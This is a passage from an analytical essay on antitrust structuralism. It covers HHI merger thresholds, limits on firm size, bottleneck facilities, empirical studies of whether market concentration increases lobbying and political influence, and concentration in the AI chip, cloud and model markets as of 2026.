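Khan made her name with *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), an article she wrote as a law student. Amazon had by then grown for two decades while reporting small profits or losses, and investors kept bidding up its shares. Khan argued that such investors make predatory pricing more plausible than courts had come to believe. Courts regarded it as rare because a company can't be sure of recovering its losses later. But a company whose shareholders reward growth and are willing to wait, she argued, can sustain losses for years. It can also recover them where a judge would not look, for example by raising prices on other products or charging suppliers more.

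One of her examples is Amazon's purchase of Quidsi, the company behind the website Diapers.com. Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon in 2009. Amazon then cut its prices for baby products by as much as 30 percent and started a discount program for parents. Quidsi's growth slowed, its investors became reluctant to put in more money, and in 2010 it sold itself to Amazon for about $545 million. The FTC reviewed the purchase and let it proceed. A court that looked only at the price war would have seen parents paying less for diapers, but Amazon later made its discounts less generous.

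The episode supports Khan's claim that low prices can remove a rival, but it is weaker evidence that buyers lost in the end. Other shops kept selling diapers, and nobody knows what Quidsi would have charged if it had survived. A supporter of the consumer welfare standard could also accept her economics and ask courts to revise the recoupment rule from the cigarette case, without adopting a new idea of harm.

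Her other argument is harder to absorb in this way. Amazon competes with merchants who depend on its marketplace and often on its warehouses. It learns from their sales which products are worth copying, so a rival's success can strengthen Amazon. Khan therefore proposed that enforcers examine whether a company's structure creates conflicts of interest and whether it could use an advantage in one line of business to win another. She suggested that the government either try to restore competition, by presuming that a dominant platform's below-cost prices are predatory and limiting its mergers with companies in related businesses, or accept the platform's dominance and regulate it like a public utility.

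The argument about predatory pricing does not apply to the AI-run firm, which sells well above its cost and never needed investors willing to wait for profits. The structural argument would apply only if other businesses came to depend on the firm. Khan's article applies better to a company that buys its market position with borrowed money than to one whose costs are much lower than everyone else's.

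### Measuring concentration

Structuralists need something a court can measure, and the measure used longest is market concentration. Its main legal basis is *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). Jonathan Kanter's *Merger Enforcement Sixty Years After Philadelphia National Bank* calls it a foundational decision for mergers in all industries. The second- and third-largest commercial banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge. The merged bank would have held at least 30 percent of the business in the city and its suburbs, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44 to 59 percent. The Supreme Court held that a merger which gives one firm an undue share and significantly increases concentration is so likely to lessen competition that judges must block it, unless the firms produce clear evidence to the contrary. The Court did not name the lowest share that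 would count as undue, but said 30 percent clearly did.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Once the government proves market shares, which is relatively easy, the firms have to show why the usual inference is wrong. The banks argued that a larger bank could compete with New York banks for big loans and bring business to Philadelphia. The Court replied that such benefits could not save a merger that lessened competition. Its reasoning about market shares came mostly from the Harvard economists, but its refusal to weigh competition against the city's prosperity seems closer to Brandeis's thinking.

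Enforcers now measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the Department of Justice gives the example of five equal firms, which score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

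so a merger between a firm with 20 percent and one with 5 percent adds 200 points, whatever the rest of the market looks like.

The Department of Justice and FTC's *2023 Merger Guidelines* contain two presumptions based on these numbers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The merging firms can rebut both presumptions. The law firm Cravath traces the 30 percent figure to the Philadelphia case and notes that the HHI thresholds return to those in the 1982 guidelines.

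In a market where six firms have shares of 20, 20, 20, 20, 15 and 5 percent, the HHI is 4 × 400 + 225 + 25, or 1,850. If a firm with 20 percent buys the firm with 5 percent, the square of their combined share (625) replaces the sum of their separate squares (425), so the index rises by 200 to 2,050. The agencies would presume harm even though the merged firm has only a quarter of the market. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the previous guidelines, from 2010, set the thresholds at an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. This merger would have met neither threshold.

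The test based on share can apply even when the HHI is low. Suppose a firm with 29 percent of the market buys one with 2 percent, and 69 other firms have 1 percent each. The HHI after the merger is only 1,030, far below 1,800. But the merged firm has 31 percent, and the index has risen by 116, so the agencies would presume harm in this case too.

Khan and Kanter ran the two agencies when the guidelines appeared, but their successors kept the guidelines. In February 2025 the new FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in a memorandum, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson 2025), that they remained in effect and would guide the agency until it adopted revisions. They appear to still be in force as of December 2026. Ferguson called them largely a restatement of earlier versions and of case law, and argued that guidelines become worthless to businesses and courts if every new administration rewrites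 them. Neither reason has much to do with Brandeis. The guidelines also don't bind judges. The Supreme Court has not decided the merits of a merger case since 1975, and some lower courts have read the Clayton Act as mainly about economic welfare. The Congressional Research Service therefore considered it an open question whether courts would treat market structure as important in its own right.

Plaintiffs can use a structuralist measure to reach a conclusion about consumer welfare. In December 2026, the FTC and a bipartisan group of states sued to stop Cintas, the largest American supplier of uniform rental and laundry services, from buying its main rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion. *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Cintas-UniFirst merger* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the merged company's share of the market for national customers at more than half. A 50 percent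 share contributes 2,500 points to the HHI, and the merger would raise the index by more than 100 if UniFirst brought just over one of those 50 percentage points. The harm that the states describe is higher prices for businesses, which would pass them on to consumers.

The HHI has large gaps as a detector of political danger. The AI-run firm took its market from its rivals, whether 20 or 200, without buying any of them, so no merger rule applied even though the index rose to 10,000. The index would also miss the pool of investors described earlier, which has stakes in hundreds of markets. If the pool had no share in a market and bought a firm with 5 percent of it, the index would not rise (2 × 0 × 5 = 0). The index is also the same for a monopoly in shoelaces as for a monopoly in electricity, although only the electricity monopoly could threaten a government.

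### Limits on absolute size

A rule about absolute size would close some of these gaps. In the 1970s American companies often bought firms in unrelated industries, creating conglomerates. Merger law could rarely block these deals because they did not make any single market more concentrated. Senator Edward Kennedy responded in 1979 with S. 600, the Small and Independent Business Protection Act. The bill would have banned any merger between two companies that each had more than $2 billion in assets or sales, roughly $9 billion in today's money. Two companies that each had more than $350 million could have merged only if they showed that the deal would substantially help competition or efficiency, or sold off businesses as large as the smaller partner. A company above $350 million would also have needed one of these defenses to buy a leading firm with at least 20 percent of a sizable market.

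Under S. 600, the government would not have had to define a market for the largest mergers, and no economist could have testified that prices would fall. The bill was unusually clear for antitrust legislation, but Congress never passed it. It also had an obvious loophole, since a patient buyer could have bought hundreds of companies below the $350 million line as long as none of them led its market. Like the Clayton Act, the bill would have left a firm free to grow by winning customers.

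Teachout would go further and have statutes limit how large a company may become, according to Hovenkamp, who cites her book *Break 'Em Up* (2020). Such a cap could apply to internal growth, so it is the only rule discussed so far that might stop the AI-run firm from becoming powerful through low prices alone. It would also require the firm to turn away customers or split itself in two just when demand for its product was highest. Hovenkamp objects that scale is a major source of lower prices and better quality in many markets, especially those where a service becomes more useful as more people join. A cap would deny buyers those gains even if the company had no interest in politics.

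Legislators would also have to choose what to cap. Suppose the limit is $50 billion in annual sales. A supermarket chain with sales of $100 billion and a profit margin of 2 percent earns $2 billion. A company with sales of $10 billion and the AI-run firm's margin, 14 out of every 19 dollars, earns about $7.4 billion. The cap breaks up the supermarket chain and spares the company with more than three times as much money to spend on politics. A limit on the number of employees would work even less well, since a company that uses AI systems for most of its work may employ hardly anyone. Profit or market value would be a better measure of political money, but accountants can move profit between companies, and market value changes with every day's trading. Legislators who wanted to cap economic rent would probably choose a tax instead of an antitrust rule.

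### Control of what others need

Structuralists' concern about dependence may be distinct from their concern about size and concentration. In 1912 the Supreme Court considered a group of railroads that owned the terminals and river crossings at St. Louis. Competing railroads could not practically serve the city or pass through it without using these facilities. The Court ordered the owners to admit other railroads on reasonable terms. The owners' power came from their competitors' dependence on the facilities, not from their size in the national economy or, in a sense, their share of rail traffic.

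Governments have dealt with such bottlenecks in two ways. A separation rule forbids the owner to compete with the businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railroad with its own coal mine had a reason to give other mines bad service. An equal-access rule lets the owner compete but requires it to serve its rivals on the same terms as itself. The settlement that broke up the American telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984 used both, separating the local telephone companies from the long-distance business and requiring them to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) argued for extending separation rules to online platforms.

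Equal treatment may not be enough, because a company can charge its rivals the same price as its own division and still drive them out. Suppose a company supplies an input that costs it $5, and also competes with other retailers to sell the finished product for $20. Turning the input into the product costs every retailer another $10. If the company charges all retailers $12 for the input, including its own retail division, each has costs of $22 and loses $2 on every sale. The independent retailers close. The company's division also loses $2 on paper, but the company makes $7 on the input, so it is $5 ahead on every unit. To prevent this, a regulator would have to supervise the price of the input as well as the equality of terms.

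Separation removes the motive to price retailers out of business. An input supplier with no retail division needs its customers to survive, so it cannot charge them more than $10 for long. This makes the retailers safer, but the supplier still earns $5 on every unit, as it did before, so it has just as much money it could spend on influence. Separation also does not end the government's dependence on the input, if it has any. For that, the government would need an alternative supplier or the ability to run the facility itself.

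Even so, this version of structuralism comes closest to addressing the danger in question, because looking for bottlenecks means looking at who can refuse to supply whom. American courts have become less willing to do this. The Supreme Court had never adopted a general duty to share essential facilities, and in the Verizon case it declined to adopt one. Congress can still require separation or access industry by industry, if it identifies the bottleneck before the owner can block the law.

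### Pooled songs and the cost of clear rules

The main economic objection is that concentration can rise because people have found a better way to trade. *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1979) is a good example. A radio station needs the owner's permission to play a copyrighted song. Most American composers and publishers had put their songs into one of two pools, ASCAP with about three million songs and BMI with about one million. Each pool sold blanket licenses, which let a broadcaster play anything in its collection as often as it liked for a single fee. The television network CBS sued, arguing that composers who sold at a common price were fixing prices.

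In a literal sense they were, but separate deals would have been far too expensive. With 20,000 composers and 5,000 stations, there could be 100 million individual contracts. Only 30,000 are needed if each composer joins one of two pools and each station buys from both. The pools also watched for unlicensed use, which few composers could afford to do alone. The Supreme Court called the blanket license partly a different product, one that no single composer could offer, and refused to condemn it without a fuller inquiry. On further review, an appeals court rejected CBS's claim. Measured crudely by number of songs, two pools with 75 and 25 percent of the market have an HHI of 6,250, while the HHI for thousands of separate owners would have been near zero. But the pools brought composers money they could not otherwise have collected and gave stations legal access to nearly all popular music.

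A defender of concentration thresholds can point out that these pools operated under unusual restraints. Court decrees left composers free to license their songs directly, and a judge could set ASCAP's fee if a broadcaster disputed it. For a Brandeisian, these restraints matter more than the HHI, because they limit what the pool can force anyone to do. The case is therefore a strong objection to the view that concentration is harmful in itself, but a much weaker objection to the view that unaccountable private power is. CBS also had a real grievance, since one more song costs nothing extra under a blanket license, which leaves composers little reason to compete on price.

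Structuralists reply more broadly that clear rules are worth some lost efficiency. Vaheesan points to the Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s, which read Congress as preferring a decentralized economy even where consolidation would have brought economies of scale. He favors rules because judges can apply them without asking economists to predict the effects of each merger or practice. He also thinks vague standards and opaque procedures make political favoritism easier, which turns one of the mainstream's own arguments against it. Teachout similarly wants "administrable, publicly legible rules, with less discretion for judges", a phrase Hovenkamp quotes in order to criticize it. Khan wants an agency to write many of these rules because courts that proceed case by case fall behind changes in business.

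A legislature could exempt music pools from such a rule. But each exemption gives other companies a reason to lobby for their own, and a long list of exemptions would bring back the disputes the rule was meant to end.

How much a size limit harms buyers depends on their share of the efficiency gains it prevents. If a strict limit had kept the AI-run firm out and left the market to its old competitors, total surplus would have been $1,214.50 lower. Buyers would have lost only $80.50 of that, because the firm was keeping the rest, and many people would accept so small a loss to prevent an unaccountable monopoly. If the firm had charged $10, the same rule would have cost buyers $850, even if the firm would never have tried to gain political influence.

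## Whether economic power turns into political power

Giving up $80.50 of consumer surplus to keep out an unaccountable monopoly makes sense only if economic power tends to become political power. That idea depends on a chain of separate claims. Structuralists have often treated the idea as obvious, but economists have begun to test several of the claims against records of mergers, lobbying and legislation.

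### The argument step by step

The economist Luigi Zingales gave the best-known modern version in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that controlled the Florentine Republic. Economic power brings political power, which brings more economic power. The argument has four premises:

1. Concentration gives firms economic rents.
2. Firms spend some of these rents on political influence.
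3. An industry with fewer, larger firms finds it easier to pay for influence that benefits all of them.
4. Influence brings laws or favors that protect the rents.

Protected rents can then pay for more influence. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes Zingales as arguing that market power gives firms both the means and the motive to seek political power. The means are spare profits, and the motive is that a firm with large profits has more to lose from a hostile law.

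The premise about fewer, larger firms comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a $3 million lobbying campaign would win a $10 million tax break for an industry of ten equal firms. Each firm would gain $1 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. If mergers reduced the ten firms to two equal ones, each would gain $5 million, and either would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Tim Wu concludes that more concentrated industries will corrupt politics more. But trade associations exist partly to collect lobbying money from many firms, so his conclusion depends on how poorly they do this.

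Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, add a reason that does not depend on free-riding. Competing firms undercut one another and so pass part of the value of a political favor on to buyers. In the paper's model, a favorable regulation R raises the price buyers will pay for the industry's product, as a tariff on a foreign substitute might. Officials would prefer no such regulation, so the firms have to compensate them with lobbying worth wR²/2, where w measures how much the officials mind.

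We can use the numbers from the earlier monopoly example. Demand is now P = 100 + R − Q, each unit costs $20 to make, and w is 4. Two firms that compete by choosing quantities earn a combined profit of 2(80 + R)²/9, while a monopolist earns (80 + R)²/4. The officials choose the R that maximizes the industry's profit minus their own loss of 2R².

| Market | Profit with no favor | Size of favor (R) | Lobbying | Profit with favor, before lobbying |
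|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two firms | 1,422 | 10 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Monopoly | 1,600 | 11.4 | 261 | 2,090 |

With very many firms, competition drives profit to zero whatever the regulation, so no firm lobbies. When two firms merge into a monopoly, lobbying rises by about 31 percent, even though the merged firm is no bigger than the two firms combined. This result assumes that both firms want the same regulation. If a market leader and its challenger had been lobbying against each other, a merger would remove their reason to do so, and lobbying could fall.

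Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya model how market power and political influence reinforce each other in *Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022). Their policymaker has interests of his own and, as Cowgill and colleagues describe it, "manages competition" to protect the leading firm, which reduces competition and innovation. Callander and his coauthors also find a limit to this reinforcement. Once a firm has too much market power, its interests and the policymaker's diverge, plausibly because a firm with no serious challenger has little reason to pay for protection. This does not necessarily help buyers, since the market can become even less efficient. It also does little for accountability, because officials have less leverage over a firm that no longer needs them.

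### Money, information and dependence

A firm can spend money to influence a government. In the United States, most of this money goes to lobbying. Businesses accounted for 87 percent of all lobbying spending in 2019, but in the 2017–18 election cycle they accounted for only 36 percent of contributions from political action committees (PACs), which raise and donate campaign money.

Lobbyists also give officials information, and officials who know little about an industry may have few other places to get it. Before Congress relaxed the rules for small and medium-sized banks in 2018, the president of Silicon Valley Bank told a congressional committee in writing that stricter rules would leave less money to lend to growing companies. Another regional bank, Signature, put Barney Frank, who had co-written the law that Congress relaxed, on its board after he came out in favor of relief for such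 banks. Officials can also come from industry. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counts three former senior employees of the National Automobile Dealers Association in the current administration, including one at the federal agency for highway safety.

The remaining channel is the government's dependence on a firm or industry. American car dealerships employ about 1.1 million people and bring in 10 to 20 percent of state sales tax revenue. They operate everywhere, whereas carmakers have factories in only a few states. Economists have suggested that this is why state laws favor dealers over carmakers, for example by forbidding carmakers from selling directly to the public.

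Dependence is more dangerous when only one supplier can provide what the government needs. Akimitsu points out that a critical input is often a small part of the cost of the final product, so a higher price for it does little damage compared with losing it altogether. Most of the research Akimitsu cites on this kind of leverage is about states, going back to Albert Hirschman's 1945 study of how large countries exploit smaller trading partners. A company that is a government's only supplier could have similar leverage, but there is much less evidence about companies.

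Nearly all the statistical evidence on economic and political power concerns lobbying expenditure. Much of that money pays for people who supply information, so the figures combine two of the channels, but they omit dependence. Agriculture shows how misleading the figures can be. Farm businesses and their associations spent only $179 million on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2017, about 0.3 percent of the total, yet the farm lobby is reputed to be very strong. That reputation may be wrong, but farmers may also have little organized opposition, and almost every legislator from a rural district needs their votes.

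### Lobbying after a merger

Cowgill and colleagues studied companies that filed public accounts in the United States from 1999 to 2017. A merged company usually has a larger lobbying budget than either of its parts simply because it combines their budgets. The researchers therefore added up the lobbying of companies that would later merge, starting years before the merger, and checked whether the total rose afterward. They also controlled for the companies' combined revenue.

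The first method compares companies before and after a merger, using companies that did not merge as a control group. It finds that the average merger raised lobbying by about $70,000 per half-year. The second method uses the fact that mergers come in waves. A company that earned most of its revenue in an industry where mergers had become popular was more likely to merge, for reasons that had less to do with its own political plans. With this method, the estimated rise was $140,000 to $180,000 per half-year. Across the two methods, the increase is roughly 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spent on lobbying. PAC contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some tests this rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

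Mergers also brought new companies into politics. In 84 percent of cases, neither a company nor any of its future merger partners lobbied during the period. A merger raised the chance that a company would start an in-house lobbying team by about 1.5 percentage points by the first method and about 7 by the second. Companies that set up such a team went on to lobby in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. The industry's trade associations also spent $150,000 to $210,000 more per half-year for each merger.

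Lobbying increased little in the six months before a merger, which does not fit the explanation that companies were lobbying to get it approved. Nor did executives spend more of their calls with investors discussing political risk, as they might have if the merged company had attracted hostile attention and needed to defend itself. A third explanation is harder to rule out, because new technology or regulation often sets off a merger wave and either could lead companies to lobby more even if they never merged. The first method gave similar results when the economists compared only companies in the same industry and half-year, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

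The effect was larger for companies above the median size and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. But the median company had sales of only about $19 million per half-year, so the result is of little use for judging the very largest companies. ITIF's *Oops! It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023) reports the opposite for 25 of the largest mergers between 2000 and 2019. Two years after these mergers, the merged companies were spending an average of $1.6 million less on lobbying than their parts had together spent the year before the merger. ITIF, a think tank that opposes the neo-Brandeisians, concedes that its analysis does not establish cause, and it did not compare the merged companies with similar ones that stayed apart. Still, a merger could reduce lobbying spending, since a very large merged company might well close one of its two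 Washington offices. Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain for the very largest companies, which are the ones structuralists worry about most.

### Comparing whole industries

If economic concentration were a major cause of political influence, lobbying in concentrated industries should differ from lobbying in fragmented ones. For *Testing Political Antitrust*, McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) assembled nearly a million federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017, covering more than 42,000 participants. They measured political concentration as the share of lobbying spending by the top spenders, much as economists measure market concentration from the shares of the top firms.

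They found no positive correlation between the two, and in some of their models the correlation was negative and statistically significant. Concentrated industries also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, which is evidence against Wu's claim that such industries coordinate more easily. On average, only about 39 of the top 100 firms by revenue were also among the top 100 by lobbying.

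Large firms spent more on lobbying than small ones, but their lobbying grew more slowly than their revenue. If lobbying rose by a hypothetical 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue, a firm with four times the revenue of another would spend only twice as much on lobbying. McCarty and Shahshahani also found that lobbying responded to revenue in about the same way among the top firms in a sector as among the others, so dominance did not seem to make lobbying more rewarding.

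The comparison's main weakness is that it defines industries too broadly. Its roughly twenty sectors include one for all of manufacturing and another that combines soybean farms with fishing and forestry. No firm could have market power over a sector like that, and a wave of mergers among steelmakers, for example, could fail to show up in the manufacturing average. In an earlier study of narrower industries, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2008) found that those with a higher share of large firms lobbied more, and that this helped explain which industries got protection from imports. Trade policy may be a special case, but her result is a reason not to treat the lack of correlation across broad sectors as settled.

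Some structuralist work is also weak. In 2021 the American Economic Liberties Project, a neo-Brandeisian advocacy group, reported that lobbying in three industries rose as they became more concentrated. ITIF objected that the group had chosen the delay between concentration and lobbying that best fit the data. In one version, the relationship was not significant with a three-year delay but very strong with a four-year delay. There is no obvious reason why companies would take four years rather than three to turn profits into lobbying.

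### Small firms and state legislatures

Car dealers are useful for studying corporate power, even though most American dealerships belong to owners with only one or two of them. Dealers care a great deal about state law, and researchers can use state records to follow both their lobbying and some of its results. *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry* (Moshary and Slattery, 2024) uses records from 27 states. It identifies the largest one-year purchase of dealerships by a single group in each state, which yields 28 mergers with an average of about 7.5 dealerships each.

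After these mergers, annual lobbying spending by the state dealers' association and the merging firms rose by 55 to 70 percent. In the average state, that was an increase of $135,000 to $175,000, roughly the cost of one more lobbyist. The mergers raised the average state's HHI from 66 to 80, based on the number of dealerships each group owned. Both HHI values are far below the thresholds in the merger guidelines.

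Moshary and Slattery used state borders to test why lobbying rose. A dealer group in the middle of Texas gets the full benefit of a favorable Texas law at all its dealerships. A group near a border gets less, because many of its customers live in the next state and pay that state's sales tax. If mergers raise lobbying by reducing free-riding, the effect should be strongest where dealers' local markets lie within one state. The estimates fit this prediction, with a rise of 89 percent for a state like Texas and 55 percent for one like New York, where large markets cross the border. In a simpler comparison of two groups of states, nearly all of the rise came from those with few cross-border markets.

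As Olson would have predicted, regional associations and dealers outside the merger became about 17 percentage points less likely to lobby in states where markets lay within the border, apparently because someone else was now doing it. The state associations already handled about 90 percent of dealers' lobbying, and where membership figures were available, more than 80 percent of dealers belonged to them. But they had not solved the free-rider problem, because a merger between two of their members still brought in more money.

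The study also tested this explanation against mere size. For 14 states, it examined whether lobbying in the state rose after the same dealer groups made their largest purchases elsewhere. The estimated rise was not statistically significant, but it was still about two-fifths of the rise after purchases within the state, and the uncertainty was wide. Size may therefore have played some part.

Moshary and Slattery also report that bills the dealers supported became 7.2 percentage points more likely to pass, from a starting point of about 45 percent. This would be the most important finding of all for the structuralist argument, because it concerns laws as well as spending. It is also the least secure. Only six states recorded lobbyists' positions on particular bills, and across those states as a whole the mergers had no detectable effect on passage. The 7.2 points come from a formula that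 relates the effect to c, the typical share of a dealer's local customers who live in the state:

change in the chance of passage = −5.37 + 5.89c

The formula gives 0.072 for the median state, where c is about 0.924. But it predicts a rise of 52 percentage points for Colorado and Montana, where c is 1, and a fall of about 25 for Massachusetts, where c is about 0.87. It seems implausible that buying a handful of dealerships changes a legislature that much. The six states probably differ in other ways that the formula attributes to their geography. Mergers may well help dealers pass laws, but this estimate is too fragile to show by how much.

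### How the findings fit together

The merger studies follow the same firms or states over time, while McCarty and Shahshahani mostly compare different parts of the economy. Suppose a concentrated industry that the government mostly leaves alone spends $1 million on lobbying, and a fragmented but heavily regulated one spends $10 million. A merger in the concentrated industry then raises its lobbying to $1.3 million. That is a substantial effect, but the fragmented industry still spends more than seven times as much. Anyone comparing the two would correctly conclude that something other than concentration explains most of the difference.

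Erik Hovenkamp accepts that mergers may lead to more lobbying but doubts that concentration is a leading cause of political influence. Many of the biggest lobbyists are in heavily regulated industries such as telecommunications and pharmaceuticals, where firms have the most to gain or lose from a change in the law. The second-biggest lobbyist from 1999 to 2017 was the National Association of Realtors, whose members work in an extremely fragmented market. Hovenkamp sees no reason to expect that firms in concentrated industries generally have more to gain from lobbying.

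In the merger model, however, firms with fewer competitors keep more of whatever the government gives them, so they have more reason to lobby. Hovenkamp also goes too far when he takes the comparison of industries to suggest that larger firms do not necessarily lobby more, since they did spend more dollars. He does not discuss the car-dealer study, which confirms his point that small firms can be powerful through a trade association but also suggests that they become more powerful when some of them merge. He does acknowledge that the evidence comes from only a few studies.

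Size and concentration seem to have different effects. When a retailer grows by opening stores in new towns, its lobbying budget grows more slowly than its sales. When two firms that want the same law merge, the merged firm spends more on lobbying than the two did separately, because it gets a larger share of the law's benefit. The number of independent firms that share a political interest within one government's territory is what matters, and market concentration is a poor measure of it. The HHI for car dealers was close to zero, and two companies in unrelated markets may want the same tax cut.

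A structuralist worried about democracy may care more about the total amount a company spends on politics than about the share of revenue it spends. A giant company can outspend a legislator ten to one in a campaign using only a tiny fraction of its sales. The finding that large firms lobby less in proportion to their revenue is good evidence against the claim that their influence is disproportionate to their size, but it does not refute the claim that their influence is too great.

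### Monopoly and the rise of the Nazis

Wu claims that monopolies and cartels helped Hitler gain power. The historian Henry Ashby Turner challenged the usual form of this claim in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). He found that before 1933 most large companies gave their political money to Hitler's conservative rivals, and that the Nazi party raised most of its funds from its own members and supporters.

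Daniel Crane, an antitrust scholar at the University of Michigan, reexamined the question in *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), using business histories and the files of the American officials who broke up German cartels after the war. He largely accepts that big business did not bring Hitler to power, but argues that economic concentration later helped Hitler consolidate his control and prepare for war.

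The central example is IG Farben, a company formed in 1925 when Germany's leading chemical firms merged. In February 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor, it gave 400,000 marks to a fund for the Nazi election campaign. That December it signed a contract in which the government guaranteed the price and sale of its synthetic gasoline, which was then too expensive to compete with imported oil. The contract gave the regime a supply of fuel that a blockade could not cut off.

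IG Farben obtained a favor that protected its profits, but it did not capture the government, so Zingales's circle does not describe this case very well. The company and the government came to depend on each other, but the government also controlled the police. If Crane is right, concentration is dangerous partly because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation a dictator needs. It is easier to win over or threaten the managers of one chemical company than the managers of fifty.

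Even this more limited claim is hard to establish from one country. Germany also had mass unemployment, a weak constitution and a violent political movement, and the United States had giant companies in the 1930s without becoming a dictatorship. The Nazis brought millions of independent farmers under a single state organization in 1933, so a fragmented industry was not much of an obstacle to them. The German case shows that a ruler can use concentrated industry, but not that smaller companies would have stopped Hitler.

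### Which premises hold in ordinary industries

Concentration often creates rents, but Demsetz's findings suggest that low costs can create them too. A firm could therefore have money to spend on politics without any merger or restraint of trade.

Some firms spend money on political influence, but rents probably don't determine how much. The average sector spends about 0.02 percent of its revenue on federal lobbying, which almost any established company could afford, yet most companies don't lobby at all. Those that do seem to respond mainly to what they could gain or lose, so the motive to lobby matters more in Zingales's argument than the means to pay for it. The means could matter more if a company wanted to buy something much more expensive than a tax break.

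The free-rider premise has the best support, since lobbying by car dealers rose most where Olson's theory predicted it would. But the mergers involved were far too small to concern a structuralist who relies on the HHI, and evidence from one industry may not apply to others.

Influence also brings favorable laws at least sometimes. Moshary and Slattery cite research on universities in which 10 percent more lobbying brought 2 to 3 percent more federal grants written into legislation. They also cite research on energy policy in which lobbying changed the chance of passage only slightly but still returned about 130 percent, because the laws were worth so much. But the biggest firms do not always get the laws they want. The 2018 banking law mainly helped banks with less than $250 billion in assets and left out much of what the largest banks wanted. McCarty and Shahshahani call this "the curse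 of mediumness", which suggests that the economically strongest firm may lose to several weaker ones with better political support.

None of these studies follows an industry through the full cycle, from a merger to more lobbying, a new law, larger profits and then still more lobbying. They also deal with influence that others can still resist. Car dealers have won laws in many states that keep manufacturers from selling directly to the public, but Tesla can campaign against those laws and legislatures can repeal them.

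## The AI industry of 2026 under each test

An AI company rarely controls everything it needs to serve its customers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT to tell a joke, the application calls on an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's data centers on chips that Nvidia designs and Taiwan's TSMC makes. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a booming market for applications that depends on an entrenched oligopoly. Their description still fits chips well, but it fits models less well than in 2024.

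The table uses chip figures from Akimitsu and cloud shares for the third quarter of 2026 from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The two estimates for models come from Akimitsu and from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

| Market | Largest supplier's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
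| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 26% (Amazon) | about 1,350 |
| Models, early 2026 (Du) | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 |
| Models, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 19% | 1,149 |

### Chips

Nvidia sells accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its gross margin was 75 percent, so its average price was about four times its direct cost. The AI-run firm in the earlier example, with a price of $19 and a cost of $5, has almost the same margin. Nvidia has to pay for research out of the difference, but its remaining profit is still one of the largest in business history.

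Under the consumer welfare standard, a high price alone does not prove a violation. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from $47.5 billion to $115.2 billion that same year, so it does not appear to have been holding back output. Competition might have produced even more chips at lower prices, but a plaintiff would also have to identify a restraint that prevented it. Enforcers have an easier case under merger law. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, the FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later.

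Nvidia's most likely new competitors are its own customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of the revenue from Nvidia's flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. Google also designs its own accelerators, which are largely why it owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025. A customer that can design its own chips can bargain over the price of Nvidia's. But TSMC manufactures both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so competition between the two can grow without making the industry less dependent on TSMC.

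Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they lie in foreign or state hands. Location is only part of the problem, since American courts can apply antitrust law to foreign conduct that directly harms American buyers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the chip-printing machines, became a monopolist largely by solving an engineering problem that its rivals abandoned, and American law does not forbid that. A structuralist could still treat ASML as a bottleneck, but breaking it up would be a poor way to get a second supplier because no other company knows how to make the machines.

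### Cloud computing

The cloud market is becoming slightly less concentrated. CRN reports that Amazon's share fell from 29 to 26 percent in a year and Microsoft's from 20 to 19, while Google's rose from 13 to 16. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered the top ten for the first time with 2 percent, as did SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, with 3 percent. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is well below 1,800, the US antitrust agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

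Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Spending reflects both price and quantity, so this figure doesn't show how much output grew. Prices have moved in both directions. Amazon cut its prices for some Nvidia chips by up to 45 percent in June 2025, then raised the price of some reserved capacity by about 15 percent in January 2026. When demand for chips exceeds supply, even competing sellers can raise prices, so a judge could not infer a restraint on competition from the increase.

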